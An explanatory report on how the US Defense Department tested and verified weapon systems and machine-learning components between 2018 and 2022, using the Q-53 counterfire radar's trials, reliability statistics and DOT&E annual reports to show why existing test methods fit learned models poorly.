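# Testing and verifying machine learning in the US Defense Department, 2018–2022

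## How the Pentagon tests systems, and what a learned component is

The US Department of Defense tests major equipment before committing to buy it in quantity. Testers measure whether a radar, a missile or a piece of software meets its written requirements, and whether troops can do their job with it. The department developed these tests for equipment whose behavior engineers specify in advance. Machine learning software instead learns its behavior from examples, and between 2018 and 2022 the department had to work out how to test it. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department set up in 2018 as its central AI organization, was responsible for much of that work. In 2022 the department merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

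The whole process is called test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Verification means checking a system against its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. A system can pass verification but fail validation because specifications leave things out. One example is an Army radar from the decade before the JAIC.

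### One radar, from requirement to production

The AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, is a truck-mounted radar made by Lockheed Martin. It tracks incoming mortar rounds, artillery shells and rockets, and computes where each will land and where it was fired from, so troops can take cover and gunners can shoot back. The Army planned to buy 136 of the standard model.

Testing starts with written requirements. The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E after its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checked the Q-53 counterfire radar against its requirements. According to DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015), the radar had to detect 85 percent of projectiles fired singly and report no more than one false target per 12 hours of operation. It also had to be available 95 percent of the time and average 185 hours between breakdowns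 serious enough to count as a "system abort".

Developmental testing comes next, during design and engineering, to find faults and check technical specifications. In early 2013 the Army tested an early production radar in cold weather in Alaska, as DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* records. The following winter, civilian crews ran the radars for 1,033 hours. Before the 2015 trial, developmental testing also exposed an error in how the radar used terrain data, which let some projectiles pass beneath its beams. Engineers identified the cause and began testing a fix. Most developmental testing is verification, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020), the test policy for the later part of the period, also instructs developmental testers to validate a system's functions in a mission context.

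In operational testing, real users operate the system. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine a weapon's effectiveness and suitability for use by typical military users. Effectiveness is whether those users can accomplish the mission with the system. Suitability is whether a unit can keep it working in the field, which includes availability, reliability and ease of repair. Testers also judge survivability, which is whether the system and its crew can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

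In April and May 2014, soldiers operated four Q-53 radars through four 72-hour live-fire scenarios at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In its summary for that year, *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System*, DOT&E called the radar suitable but neither effective nor survivable. The Army put off its decision on full production, had the software changed, and ran a second test in June 2015 with 1,542 live projectiles.

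| | Requirement | Test of 2014 | Test of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False targets per 12 hours, normal 90-degree mode | 1 | 20 | 0.7 |
| False targets per 12 hours, short-range mode | 1 | 32 | 6.6 |
| False targets per 12 hours, 360-degree mode | 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Availability | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Average hours between aborts | 185 | 115 | 62.5 |
| Effective? | | No | For single shots, yes; for mortar volleys, no |
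| Suitable? | | Yes | Yes |
| Survivable? | | No | Yes |

The mortar volley results show the difference between verification and validation. In a volley, several weapons fire at one target together, and the Army had written no requirement for the radar to handle that. DOT&E included volleys in the test anyway, because many likely enemies fire that way. The radar performed poorly against mortar volleys. DOT&E tentatively suggested that it may have registered shells arriving close together as one larger object, such as an aircraft, and so raised no alarm. In 2014 the program office had no plans to address the problem, because no requirement existed. By late 2015 the Army had drafted one, but it covered only projectiles more than two seconds apart, and half of the mortar volley fire in the test had come faster than that.

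The last step is the production decision. The Army's program executive for missiles and space approved full-rate production on December 22, 2015, and assessed the radar as effective, suitable and survivable, an Army spokesman told Defense News (*Counter Fire Radar Struggles Against Volley Fired Mortars*, 2016). The spokesman said DOT&E had "fully supported" the decision. So the radar went into full production with a missed reliability requirement and a known weakness, and with more tests planned for the fixes. This is neither unusual nor improper, since the tests exist to inform the person who makes the decision.

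### Who does what, and who can stop what

The contractor builds the system, runs its own tests and fixes the problems others find. The program office manages the purchase for the military service. Its head, the program manager, secures funding for testing, appoints a chief developmental tester, and is responsible for the test and evaluation master plan, which lists every major test with its measures, schedule and resources.

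Each service also has an operational test agency that plans and runs the trials with troops. For the Q-53 this was the Army Test and Evaluation Command; the Air Force has its Operational Test and Evaluation Center. These agencies must give the department an independent evaluation, although their budgets are not wholly independent. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have noted that money for the Army's operational tests comes through the program managers whose systems are being tested.

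Two more offices report to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The developmental test office, then called Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, handles policy for developmental testing and monitors selected programs. The under secretary approves the developmental test plan when the Pentagon's acquisition chief will make the production decision, and only advises when a service will. The Test Resource Management Center oversees test sites. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center* section, its director certifies whether the services' proposed test budgets are adequate, and no service may significantly change a test facility without the director's approval. According to a 2017 briefing hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association, the core ranges had 23 sites, more than 25,000 staff and about $4 billion a year.

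DOT&E is separate from all of these. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, and the Senate confirms the choice. The Director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition and may report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's clearance. The office oversees the trials and analyzes and reports the results, but does not run the trials itself.

The office's strongest power is its authority to approve test plans. Under the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter, the Director must approve the plan in writing, including its funding, before any operational test of a major program can begin. In fiscal 2013, the office rejected two master plans, one of them for a Navy radar, and one test plan for an electronic health record, according to DOT&E's *FY13 Activity Summary*. The Director also decides how many units of a major system the department must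 buy for testing.

The department may not take a major program beyond low-rate initial production, the limited run before full manufacture, until the Director has reported to the Secretary and Congress. In the report, the Director must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Computer modeling and simulation alone cannot satisfy the requirement for an initial operational test.

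The law requires a report, but even a damning report doesn't necessarily stop a program. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) gives a simpler account of Air Force practice, in which a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing and one that passes is cleared for the field. The statute sets no such pass mark. The Director's opinion does bring publicity and the attention of Congress, and in 2014 the Army chose to delay and fix the Q-53.

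DOT&E also cannot prevent equipment from reaching troops early. The Army had been fielding a quick-reaction version of the Q-53 since 2010, 38 radars in all, to meet an urgent request from a combat theater. When DOT&E reviewed these early sets, they were aborting about every 30 hours. In March 2014, weeks before the first full operational test, the Army approved buying 13 more radars of the standard model. When the department sends a major system into use before the full-production decision, the Director must report as soon as practicable. Congress's auditors at GAO had already criticized purchases that run ahead of testing in *Low-Rate Initial Production Used to Buy Weapon Systems Prematurely* (1994).

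The law also limits the Director to giving advice on developmental testing. The Director's approval powers cover only major programs, which mostly means expensive ones, and any others the Director designates. A small software project that the Director has not designated needs only its own service's approval for its test plan.

### What engineers mean by "reliability"

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly for a stated time under stated conditions. For the Q-53 the stated time was a 72-hour mission, and performing correctly meant getting through it without a system abort. Testers counted eight aborts in 500 hours in 2015, or one every 62.5 hours on average. If aborts arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of lasting *t* hours without one is

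R(t) = e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the average time between aborts. With *t* at 72 and *m* at 62.5 this gives 0.32, the figure that DOT&E reported. A radar that averaged the required 185 hours would have had a chance of 0.68. A brigade with two radars that can manage with one is better off: the chance that at least one of them finishes the mission was 0.53.

DOT&E had only eight aborts to work from, so its 80 percent confidence interval for the true average was wide, from 38 to 107 hours. Under the same assumption of a constant abort rate, even a radar that never failed would have to run for about 298 hours before testers could be 80 percent confident that it averaged more than 185 hours between aborts. These calculations also assume that hours on the range are representative of hours in service, and that the radar did not change during the trial.

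A false target does not count as an abort. DOT&E assessed false targets, and rockets that the radar misidentified as mortar rounds, under effectiveness rather than reliability. By this definition, a system could be highly reliable and often wrong. The Q-53 missed its reliability requirement but was still available 99 percent of the time. Five of its eight failures were software faults that the crew cleared by turning the system off and on. Anyone who asks for "reliable" artificial intelligence, as the department's ethical principles later did, has to define what counts as a failure.

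### A component that learns

The Q-53 labels a projectile as a mortar round unless it receives information that suggests otherwise, so in the 2015 test it correctly labeled every single-fired mortar round but often mislabeled rockets and artillery shells. DOT&E could state the rule behind those errors in one sentence. A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data, and its errors usually can't be explained so simply. An AI-enabled system is the combination of sensors, software and users that contains at least one learned component.

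Suppose engineers wanted to replace the mortar rule with a learned component. The commonest method is supervised learning. They would collect thousands of recorded radar tracks and label each with what the gunners had really fired. The model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters; it takes in a track and returns a probability for mortar, artillery and rocket. At first its guesses are worthless. Training software compares each guess with the label, computes a penalty for the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would make the penalty smaller. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average penalty

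(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is a track, yᵢ its label, f_θ the model and L the penalty.

A low penalty on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can more or less memorize them. So engineers hold back some of the labeled data, keep it out of training, and score the finished model on it. If the model mislabels 50 of 1,000 held-out tracks, its estimated error rate is 5 percent, give or take about 1.4 points. Organizers of public competitions guard the held-out labels closely. In the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs, they withheld the answers and had entrants submit results to a scoring server, as the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) recounts. The winner in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, missed the right label with all five of its guesses on 15.3 percent of the images, more than ten points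 better than the runner-up. (Machine learning engineers call a batch of data that they use for tuning a "validation set". This has nothing to do with validation in the defense tester's sense.)

A model's score on held-out data predicts its performance in the field only if those data resemble what it will encounter there. The National Academies committee said a data set should be sound, meaning that every example is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the examples cover the whole range of possible inputs. It judged completeness much harder to achieve. A difference between the data used in training or testing and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift. Conventional equipment can also perform worse in a new setting. In its normal 90-degree mode, the Q-53 averaged 0.7 false targets per 12 hours in the main part of the 2015 trial, but 6 when a crew set it up near a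 Marine Corps air station.

Once the scores are good enough, engineers freeze the model by fixing its parameters, then install a copy in the system. A frozen model still produces answers but no longer learns, so it stays the same while testers examine it. Some systems keep learning while in use, which the committee called "particularly vexing for testing" because the system keeps changing.

A frozen model becomes less accurate as the world around it changes. Its owners have to monitor it, which requires equipment on the aircraft or vehicle that can record the model's inputs and outputs. When performance drops, they label the new examples and retrain. This produces a new version with different parameters, which the committee advised evaluating again before it goes back into service. It also advised repeating this cycle for as long as the model is in use. Developers of self-driving cars retrain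 and redeploy their models regularly. The Q-53 radar had its two initial operational tests about a year apart, and in 2021 DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53* was still asking the Army to write the test master plan for the radar's next upgrade.

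## Why existing verification methods did not fit machine learning

When the Q-53 mislabeled rockets, DOT&E could identify the rule responsible and a programmer could have rewritten it, but a learned component contains no such rule. By 2019, several groups working for the department had tried to explain the other problems with applying the usual test methods to learned components, and they agreed on most of them.

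Most of the researchers wrote about "autonomous systems", meaning machines that interpret their surroundings and choose their own actions, which is a different subject from machine learning. A hand-coded autopilot involves no learning but still meets more situations than anyone can test, while a learned component may only flag trucks in drone video for an analyst. Some of the difficulties below come from learning and some from the complexity of the job, and the researchers did not always distinguish the two.

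In a March briefing, the Department of Defense (2015) listed TEVV as one of four research areas for its Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinates research across the department. Two months later, the group's TEVV working group issued an investment strategy for 2015 to 2018. On its web page, *Autonomy Communities of Interest* (Defense Innovation Marketplace), the group named "state-space explosion", unpredictable environments and emergent behavior among the challenges. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by DOT&E's chief scientist, Zacharias (2021), lists 17 earlier works on the subject, including the 2015 strategy and 2012 and 2016 studies by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon.

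Two of the later studies give the fullest account. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded research center, summarized academic work for a meeting between American and British officials. They took their list of ten recurring challenges from training materials that the department was then writing. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) began *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2018, when the JAIC's director asked the research organization RAND how ready the department was for artificial intelligence. They drew on 68 interviews in government, 34 in industry and universities, and six historical case studies.

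### No line of code to point to

To verify ordinary software, an engineer takes a written requirement, finds the code that should meet it, and shows that it does. Suppose a radar must not report aircraft as shells. The program might distinguish them by comparing their speed to a threshold. A reviewer can read that line of code, and a tester can try values just above and just below the threshold. If a test fails, a programmer can trace the failure back to the fault in the code. Haugh and colleagues noted that a program's logic had traditionally explained its behavior, although growing complexity had already made this less true. They wrote that machine learning "breaks this paradigm completely" because "there is no procedural logic to be traced".

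A learned classifier's code mostly multiplies and adds, and much the same program could classify radar tracks or photographs of cats. The difference is in the parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Testers commonly measure how thorough a software test is by the share of the program's lines and branches that it runs. That measure is of little use for a typical neural network, which runs nearly all of its code on the first input.

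Finding the cause of a failure also gets harder. Even after testers have ruled out the sensor, they have to work out whether the system misread its surroundings, reasoned badly from a correct reading, or chose the wrong action. They also have to tell a coding error from an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. Haugh and colleagues thought that without some way to measure the system's internal states, diagnosis would be "slow at best and impossible at worst". Even with access to the parameters, it takes a lot of work to get from the weights in layer 17 to a statement that the network seems to recognize cats by their ears.

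For the most critical software, engineers sometimes go beyond testing and prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. The IDA paper gives the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. This proof is possible because "firing" and "rotating" have exact meanings in the software. Nobody can define as exactly what a mortar round looks like on radar, and if such a definition existed, there would be little need to train a model. Proofs remain useful for properties like the turret's, but Haugh and colleagues reported fairly tight limits on the size of the programs that can be verified this way. Any later change to the program also risks invalidating the proof.

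A learned component's training data is the closest thing it has to a detailed specification, and that data can contain faults. The IDA paper mentions image classifiers that were supposed to distinguish American military equipment from Russian but instead learned to distinguish bright pictures from dark ones. Every line of code in such a program could be correct, so testers would need to check the data and labels too. In 2019 Tarraf and colleagues used the word "verification" only loosely for this, since it was not yet clear what verifying a data set involves.

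Someone also has to decide which score training should improve. In December 2018 Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told a House committee that commercial search applications favor precision over recall. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the model flags. Suppose a batch of satellite images contains 100 missile launchers. One model flags 40 objects, of which 38 are launchers, so its precision is 95 percent and its recall is 38 percent. Another flags 300 objects, of which 95 are launchers, so its precision is 32 percent and its recall is 95 percent. An analyst who will check every flagged object anyway would probably prefer the second model. A commercial model tuned for precision could therefore pass verification against its own specification but fail validation with that analyst.

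### More inputs than anyone can try

A system's state space is the set of all situations it can be in, and each added condition multiplies its size. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and rain or dry, make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. The possible inputs are far more numerous. A small grayscale picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. This figure overstates the difficulty because nearly all of those pictures are meaningless static that no camera would produce, but nobody can list the ones a camera would produce.

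Conventional systems also have huge input spaces, but testers can manage because programmers have already divided the space into cases. If a program treats every track above a certain speed alike, a few tests can represent all of them. A learned component has no list of cases that a tester could read.

The department's testers also use designed experiments, in which they vary several conditions at once according to a plan and estimate the effect of each. For ten conditions that each have two settings, 32 well-chosen runs are enough to estimate these effects. This works when effects are fairly smooth and conditions interact in simple ways. A failure that occurs only when five particular conditions coincide will appear in at most two of the 32 runs, and perhaps in none. Haugh and colleagues concluded that when a state space is extremely large and highly nonlinear, traditional designed experiments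 cannot give statistical assurance that serious failures are rare enough.

IDA argued more broadly that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) similarly described the challenge as building trust across all the situations a system might encounter. The Q-53's testers did not achieve complete coverage either. They tried a sample of conditions and relied on engineering judgment for the rest. Whether that kind of judgment still works for autonomous systems matters more than whether tests can cover every case.

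### Between and beyond the tested points

A radar that detects a given shell at 10 kilometers and at 20 will nearly always detect it at 15, because the returning signal weakens smoothly with distance. Engineers use physics of this kind to extend a few test results to many untested conditions. They have much less basis for doing this with a learned component, because training does little to constrain its behavior on inputs unlike the training examples.

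Models can fail even on inputs similar to their training examples. Tarraf and colleagues called deep learning algorithms, which use neural networks with many layers, "brittle and fragile". They cited the number and variety of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. A model that classifies one image correctly may misclassify another that looks identical to a person.

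A model's score on held-out data predicts its average performance on untested inputs of the same kind, as it did for AlexNet, but can't be used to tell what the model will do in a particular case.

Military uses often involve a different kind of data. Tarraf and colleagues compared recognizing cats in pictures from the web with recognizing missile launchers in satellite imagery, in real time, during a battle. They judged that the first task was feasible in 2019 and the second might not be, though the two may look similar to a user. Large sets of battlefield training data might not exist, and it was not yet known whether artificial data could replace them.

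Distribution shift can happen even when every picture looks familiar, because the proportion of each kind of picture can change. For example, a model might flag 95 percent of pictures that show launchers and 5 percent of those that don't. On a test set in which half of the pictures show launchers, 95 percent of its flags are correct. If only one picture in 1,000 shows a launcher once the model is in service, fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct, even though neither the model nor the appearance of launchers has changed.

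The objects a system has to recognize also change over time. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle recognizer that needs adapting as manufacturers release new models. In war, an opponent can also cause such changes on purpose by altering camouflage or tactics.

### A new model after every retraining

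Retraining a model makes its existing test evidence out of date because any of its parameters can change. A retrained model may start labeling rockets correctly but mislabel mortar rounds that it used to get right.

Engineers who modify conventional software face a milder version of this problem. They can often argue that a change to one module does not affect the others, so they retest that module thoroughly and run fewer checks on the rest. A neural network usually has no comparable division into modules.

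If a machine learning system were tested at the same pace as the Q-53, a developer who retrained it monthly would produce a dozen models between one trial and the next, and the final report would describe a model no longer in service.

### Several systems together

Emergent behavior is behavior that a group shows but no member shows alone. The department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, warns against it, and Haugh and colleagues included it among their ten challenges.

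A swarm of small drones can fail even when every drone passes its own test and meets its specification. If each drone moves away from anything that comes too close, then in a tight formation one drone's evasive move can bring it near a neighbor, which moves in turn. The disturbance can spread until the group can no longer hold its course. Testing in small groups helps a little, but ten systems already make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, without counting variations in weather.

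Learned components complicate verification when one feeds another. If a detector passes its results to a second model that ranks threats, retraining the detector changes the ranking model's inputs. The ranking model then undergoes distribution shift even though nothing outside the system has changed. It can also be hard to tell which component is at fault. Haugh and colleagues compared the problem to working out which players, and which of their habits, are winning or losing games for a soccer team.

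### Four things called "nondeterminism"

A nondeterministic system gives different results when someone repeats the same test. The department's 2018 plan for unmanned systems, which the IDA paper quotes, called for a new approach to TEVV for the most demanding "adaptive and non-deterministic systems". People use "nondeterministic" for at least four different things, each with a different effect on testing.

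| What people mean | What varies | Does a frozen copy repeat itself on an identical input? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in training | The model that comes out of the same data and code | Yes |
| Randomness when the model runs | The answer of one copy to one input | Not necessarily |
| Sensitivity to small changes | The answers to two nearly identical inputs | Yes |
| Learning after fielding | The parameters, from one day to the next | The model is not frozen |

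Training usually begins with random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data can produce models with similar average scores that make different mistakes. Tarraf and colleagues reported serious reproducibility problems in deep reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, often in a game or simulator. A test result therefore applies to the particular model tested, not to every model trained the same way. If every vehicle carries an identical copy of that model, the randomness of training causes no differences between the vehicles, because training ended before the test.

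Some models also use random numbers while they run. A route planner might pick the best of a few hundred randomly sampled paths, then sample different ones the next time. Parallel processors can also add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly. Engineers can often remove this randomness by fixing the random numbers and the order of operations, though this sometimes slows the model. Where they can't, testers repeat the trial and report how often it succeeds, as they do with the scatter of artillery shells.

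A model that is sensitive to small changes in its input can look random even when it is deterministic. Suppose a crew flies the same course past the same truck on two mornings, and the model labels it a truck the first time and a tank the second. The model received a different image on the second morning because the sun was a little higher, the aircraft was a few meters to the left, and the sensor added its own noise. If the model is deterministic and has not been changed, it will output "truck" every time engineers run it on the recorded image from the first morning. Testers can distinguish sensitivity from randomness only if the aircraft recorded the model's input.

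Learning after fielding is the hardest of these for testers, because the same input can produce a different answer a month later. In 2016 Tate, Grier and colleagues concluded in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* that it made comprehensive testing "impractical or impossible". Testers would have to predict what the system might become as well as judge what it is. But few systems worked this way. Tarraf and colleagues pointed out that machine learning normally learns offline from stored data, contrary to what was, in their view, a common misconception. They expected systems that learn continuously in use to remain "in the distant future", and based their own criticism of testing on models that do not learn in use.

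### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a simple formula for how many trials a system must pass, without a single failure, to demonstrate a given reliability. Here reliability means the chance of success in one trial, such as labeling one track correctly. If that chance is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. A tester who wants to claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C needs a run long enough that a worse system would have had less than a 1 − C chance of completing it:

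R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of trials,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. For 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

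Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times as many trials. Allowing for a failure also adds trials, and showing 99 percent reliability with one failure takes 473. If the Q-53 had handled all 1,542 projectiles in its 2015 test without an error, and each had counted as an independent trial, the record would have supported a claim of about 99.8 percent reliability. That is good for a radar but may be far too low for a component that makes thousands of decisions a day and whose mistakes can kill people.

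The same arithmetic applies to machine learning, a fuse or a parachute, provided that the trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions of use. Trials can easily fail to be independent. For example, 300 consecutive frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 300.

The conditions of use cause more trouble. Return to the imaginary learned component that labels radar tracks, and suppose that 5 percent of the tracks it meets in service come from near a busy airfield. It labels 99.9 percent of ordinary tracks correctly but only 60 percent of those near the airfield. Its reliability in service is

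0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.979

which is below the required 99 percent. If testers draw all 299 trials from a quiet desert range, the component still has a 74 percent chance of a perfect record. If they draw the trials from the true mix, its chance of passing falls below 0.2 percent. The formula asks for 299 trials either way, and nothing in the desert test record would reveal the problem.

Even with the correct mix of conditions, about 15 of the 299 trials would take place near the airfield, and 15 successes there show only about 82 percent reliability at the same confidence. A unit to be stationed at an airfield would want 299 trials there. Testers would need 306,176 trials to show 99 percent reliability separately in every combination of ten conditions with two possible values each. A simulator could run that many cheaply, but only under simulated conditions. Tarraf and colleagues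 warned that simulations are hard to ground in theory and may leave out critical elements of the real world.

Retraining resets the trial count to zero, because R applies to only one set of parameters. A team that retrains every month needs 35,940 failure-free trials a year to show 99.9 percent reliability each time. It can easily replay old recordings to the new model. But if engineers used those recordings to guide the retraining, the model may have learned those particular answers, and a perfect score is much weaker evidence. The team can reuse some of the old evidence by running both models on fresh inputs from the conditions of use. If the two disagree on 0.5 percent of them, the new model's reliability should be no more than about half a percentage point below the old one's, whatever the right answers are. Even this comparison does not work for a model that keeps learning in service,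 because R changes during the test.

### How firm the diagnosis was

Tarraf and colleagues wrote that the state of AI testing and verification was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", particularly for safety-critical systems. They called verification and validation of machine learning "largely uncharted territory" and added that the problem was not unique to the department. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) used milder wording in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, the short summary that RAND published in January 2021. They wrote there that testing and verification "cannot ensure the performance and safety of AI systems".

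These were expert judgments. The IDA team reviewed other people's research, and the RAND team combined interviews and literature with its members' own expertise. Neither team put a military system with a learned component through the usual tests to measure how many faults the tests missed. The agreement between the studies is also not fully independent confirmation, because the IDA list came from the department's own training materials. The mechanisms are better supported, since the zero-failure formula is mathematics and researchers had published many adversarial examples by then. But nobody had established how much the misfit mattered for any given system.

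### What carries over

Operational testers have never depended on reading code. DOT&E's count of the Q-53 radar's false targets would have meant the same if the radar had contained a neural network. A requirement for the whole system, such as the limit on those false targets, still applies when nobody can trace it to a line of code. Existing methods fit machine learning least well for verifying the component itself and for extending results to untested conditions.

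Much of systems engineering still applies for the same reason. Engineers can still divide a system into parts, specify what passes between them, and surround a learned component with ordinary software that they can check in the usual way, such as the lock that keeps a turning turret from firing. In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) matched ten challenges to both existing and possible new test methods. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) later recommended test designs that keep the core principles of systems engineering and add elements specific to AI. Smith and colleagues noted that good testing may sometimes favor a simpler model that is easier to assess, if it still meets the mission's needs.

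Tarraf and colleagues cautioned against treating AI testing as software testing, as some of their interviewees tended to do. They wrote that software testing was itself an unsolved problem for large programs and only a small part of what AI required.

Designed experiments can still show which conditions hurt a machine learning system's performance, and estimate average performance where it changes gradually. The department has kept them. In the preface to its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the acting head of developmental testing lists "scientific test and analysis techniques", which include designed experiments, alongside newer methods such as run-time assurance and adversarial testing. However, designed experiments are weak evidence that no combination of conditions would be disastrous.

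The department can also approve a model only for certain sensors, places and targets, so that testers have fewer conditions to sample and the 299 trials become meaningful again. Whether those limits will hold depends on the job. Tarraf and colleagues sorted military applications by how much control the department has over the surroundings, how plentiful data and computing power are, how fast the system must answer, and how much damage a failure does. Personnel and health records are at the easy end because the forms change slowly and a clerk can usually correct a mistake. The RAND team expected such systems to be widely used within five years, given enough investment, and most battlefield systems to take more than ten.

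On a battlefield, somebody also has to notice when the system is operating outside the conditions it was approved for. Several people in industry told Tarraf and colleagues at RAND that monitoring a system in real time was a practical alternative to verifying it beforehand. The RAND team replied that this works only if the monitor detects trouble early enough, the consequences are manageable, and the operators can manage without the system while it is offline. A records office can usually meet those conditions, but a radar crew under mortar fire may not be able to switch off its radar.

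## What the operational test office warned of, 2018–2022

DOT&E had more power over this problem than the researchers who had described it, because it had authority over test plans. It could in principle have refused any plan that treated a learned component like ordinary software, but it would first have had to tell testers what to do instead.

DOT&E mentioned the difficulty of testing artificial intelligence in every annual report from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022, and from January 2021 it also published plans for its own work on the subject. By the end of 2022 it had not issued rules on testing AI that program managers and testers had to follow; its manual came later.

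Each annual report covers a fiscal year, which ends on September 30. Robert Behler, Director from late 2017, signed the reports for fiscal 2018 to 2020. Nickolas Guertin took office on December 20, 2021, after DOT&E staff had finished the fiscal 2021 report. He reviewed it and endorsed its findings.

| Fiscal year | Author of the introduction | Leading topics | Uses of "artificial intelligence" |
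|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Behler | Software and cybersecurity | 1 |
| 2019 | Behler | Cybersecurity, realistic test conditions, space | 1 |
| 2020 | Behler | Earlier operational testing, the F-35, ranges, space, cybersecurity | 2 |
| 2021 | Staff | Software and cybersecurity | 2 |
| 2022 | Guertin | Faster testing, joint missions, systems that change | 4 |

In the fiscal 2020 introduction, Behler wrote six paragraphs on cybersecurity, five on test ranges and four on space, but mentioned AI only in one list and one sentence. This is consistent with the word counts, though they are a crude measure.

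### Guidance promised, 2018 and 2019

DOT&E oversaw 232 programs in fiscal 2018. Its *FY 2018 Annual Report* (2018) has articles on dozens of them, and no article title mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. In the introduction, Behler put AI in a two-paragraph section on "emergent technologies", alongside hypersonic missiles, directed energy (lasers and high-power microwaves) and quantum systems. He wrote that they would all require better test infrastructure, new methods and new skills.

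Behler was calmer about autonomy, since the department had been testing and fielding systems with autonomous functions for several decades. In December 2018, he reported that DOT&E was developing operational test standards for autonomy in weapons, in accordance with Directive 3000.09, and would offer guidance as the services worked out how to use the new technologies.

A year later, in DOT&E's *FY 2019 Annual Report*, Behler named cybersecurity, realistic test conditions and space as "my greatest challenges". He mentioned AI in only one clause, on funding for research into test methods. In the resources chapter at the back of the report, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office warned that autonomous systems "may learn and evolve over time". It said testers would need new methods, test beds, simulations and ranges to observe such systems, and staff from several disciplines to understand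 them. The office repeated this passage almost word for word the following year.

### Ten million dollars for test tools

The same chapter recorded the office's first specific spending on the problem. Congress had given DOT&E $150 million in the 2019 defense appropriations act to modernize test infrastructure for new technologies. The office and the Test Resource Management Center decided together how to divide the money.

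| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2019 report | Fiscal 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonics | 55 | 55 |
| Directed energy | 50 | 57 |
| Big data analytics | 25 | 28 |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | 10 | none |
| Autonomy and cyberspace | 10 | 10 |

The $10 million for AI was for tools to "stress" data-fusion algorithms, which combine reports from several sensors into a single picture. If a radar, a camera and a radio receiver each report an object, the algorithm has to determine whether there are one, two or three objects. A tool to stress it would presumably delay, withhold or contradict some of the reports and record when the algorithm made mistakes.

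In its *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2020, DOT&E explained that it had moved the money for these tools to directed energy and data analytics because of "limited options for developing effective test tools". Judging by the two sets of figures, directed energy received $7 million and data analytics $3 million. DOT&E did not describe the options it had considered or say whether it lacked ideas, suppliers or time.

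After the change, none of the items listed under the $150 million was for testing AI. The remaining "autonomy" money paid for software that tests other systems by autonomously imitating hackers. The data analytics were for evaluating new aircraft.

In the fiscal 2019 introduction, Behler wrote that the office and the Test Resource Management Center had "funded more research" into AI test methods. A year later, DOT&E described the $10 million as an investment the center had "proposed". Behler may have had other research in mind as well, but anyone who read only the first report would have thought the work was under way.

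The sum was small, and the department kept funding AI test technology. A later budget exhibit has a separate line for "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test", with what appears to be $21 million for fiscal 2022 and $99 million for fiscal 2023. The lost $10 million is better evidence of how few usable tools there were in 2020 than of indifference to AI, because two offices with money set aside for this purpose could not find a convincing way to spend it.

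### Skills and simulators, fiscal 2020

DOT&E's *FY 2020 Annual Report*, Behler's last, contains his bluntest warning about the workforce. He listed three needs: better cybersecurity test tools, a deep understanding of enemy techniques, and the innovation to "adopt, test, and manage" systems that use AI. Together, he wrote, these required "a skillset that does not exist in DoD today". He added that the department could not build it internally because private companies would always offer better pay and more flexibility.

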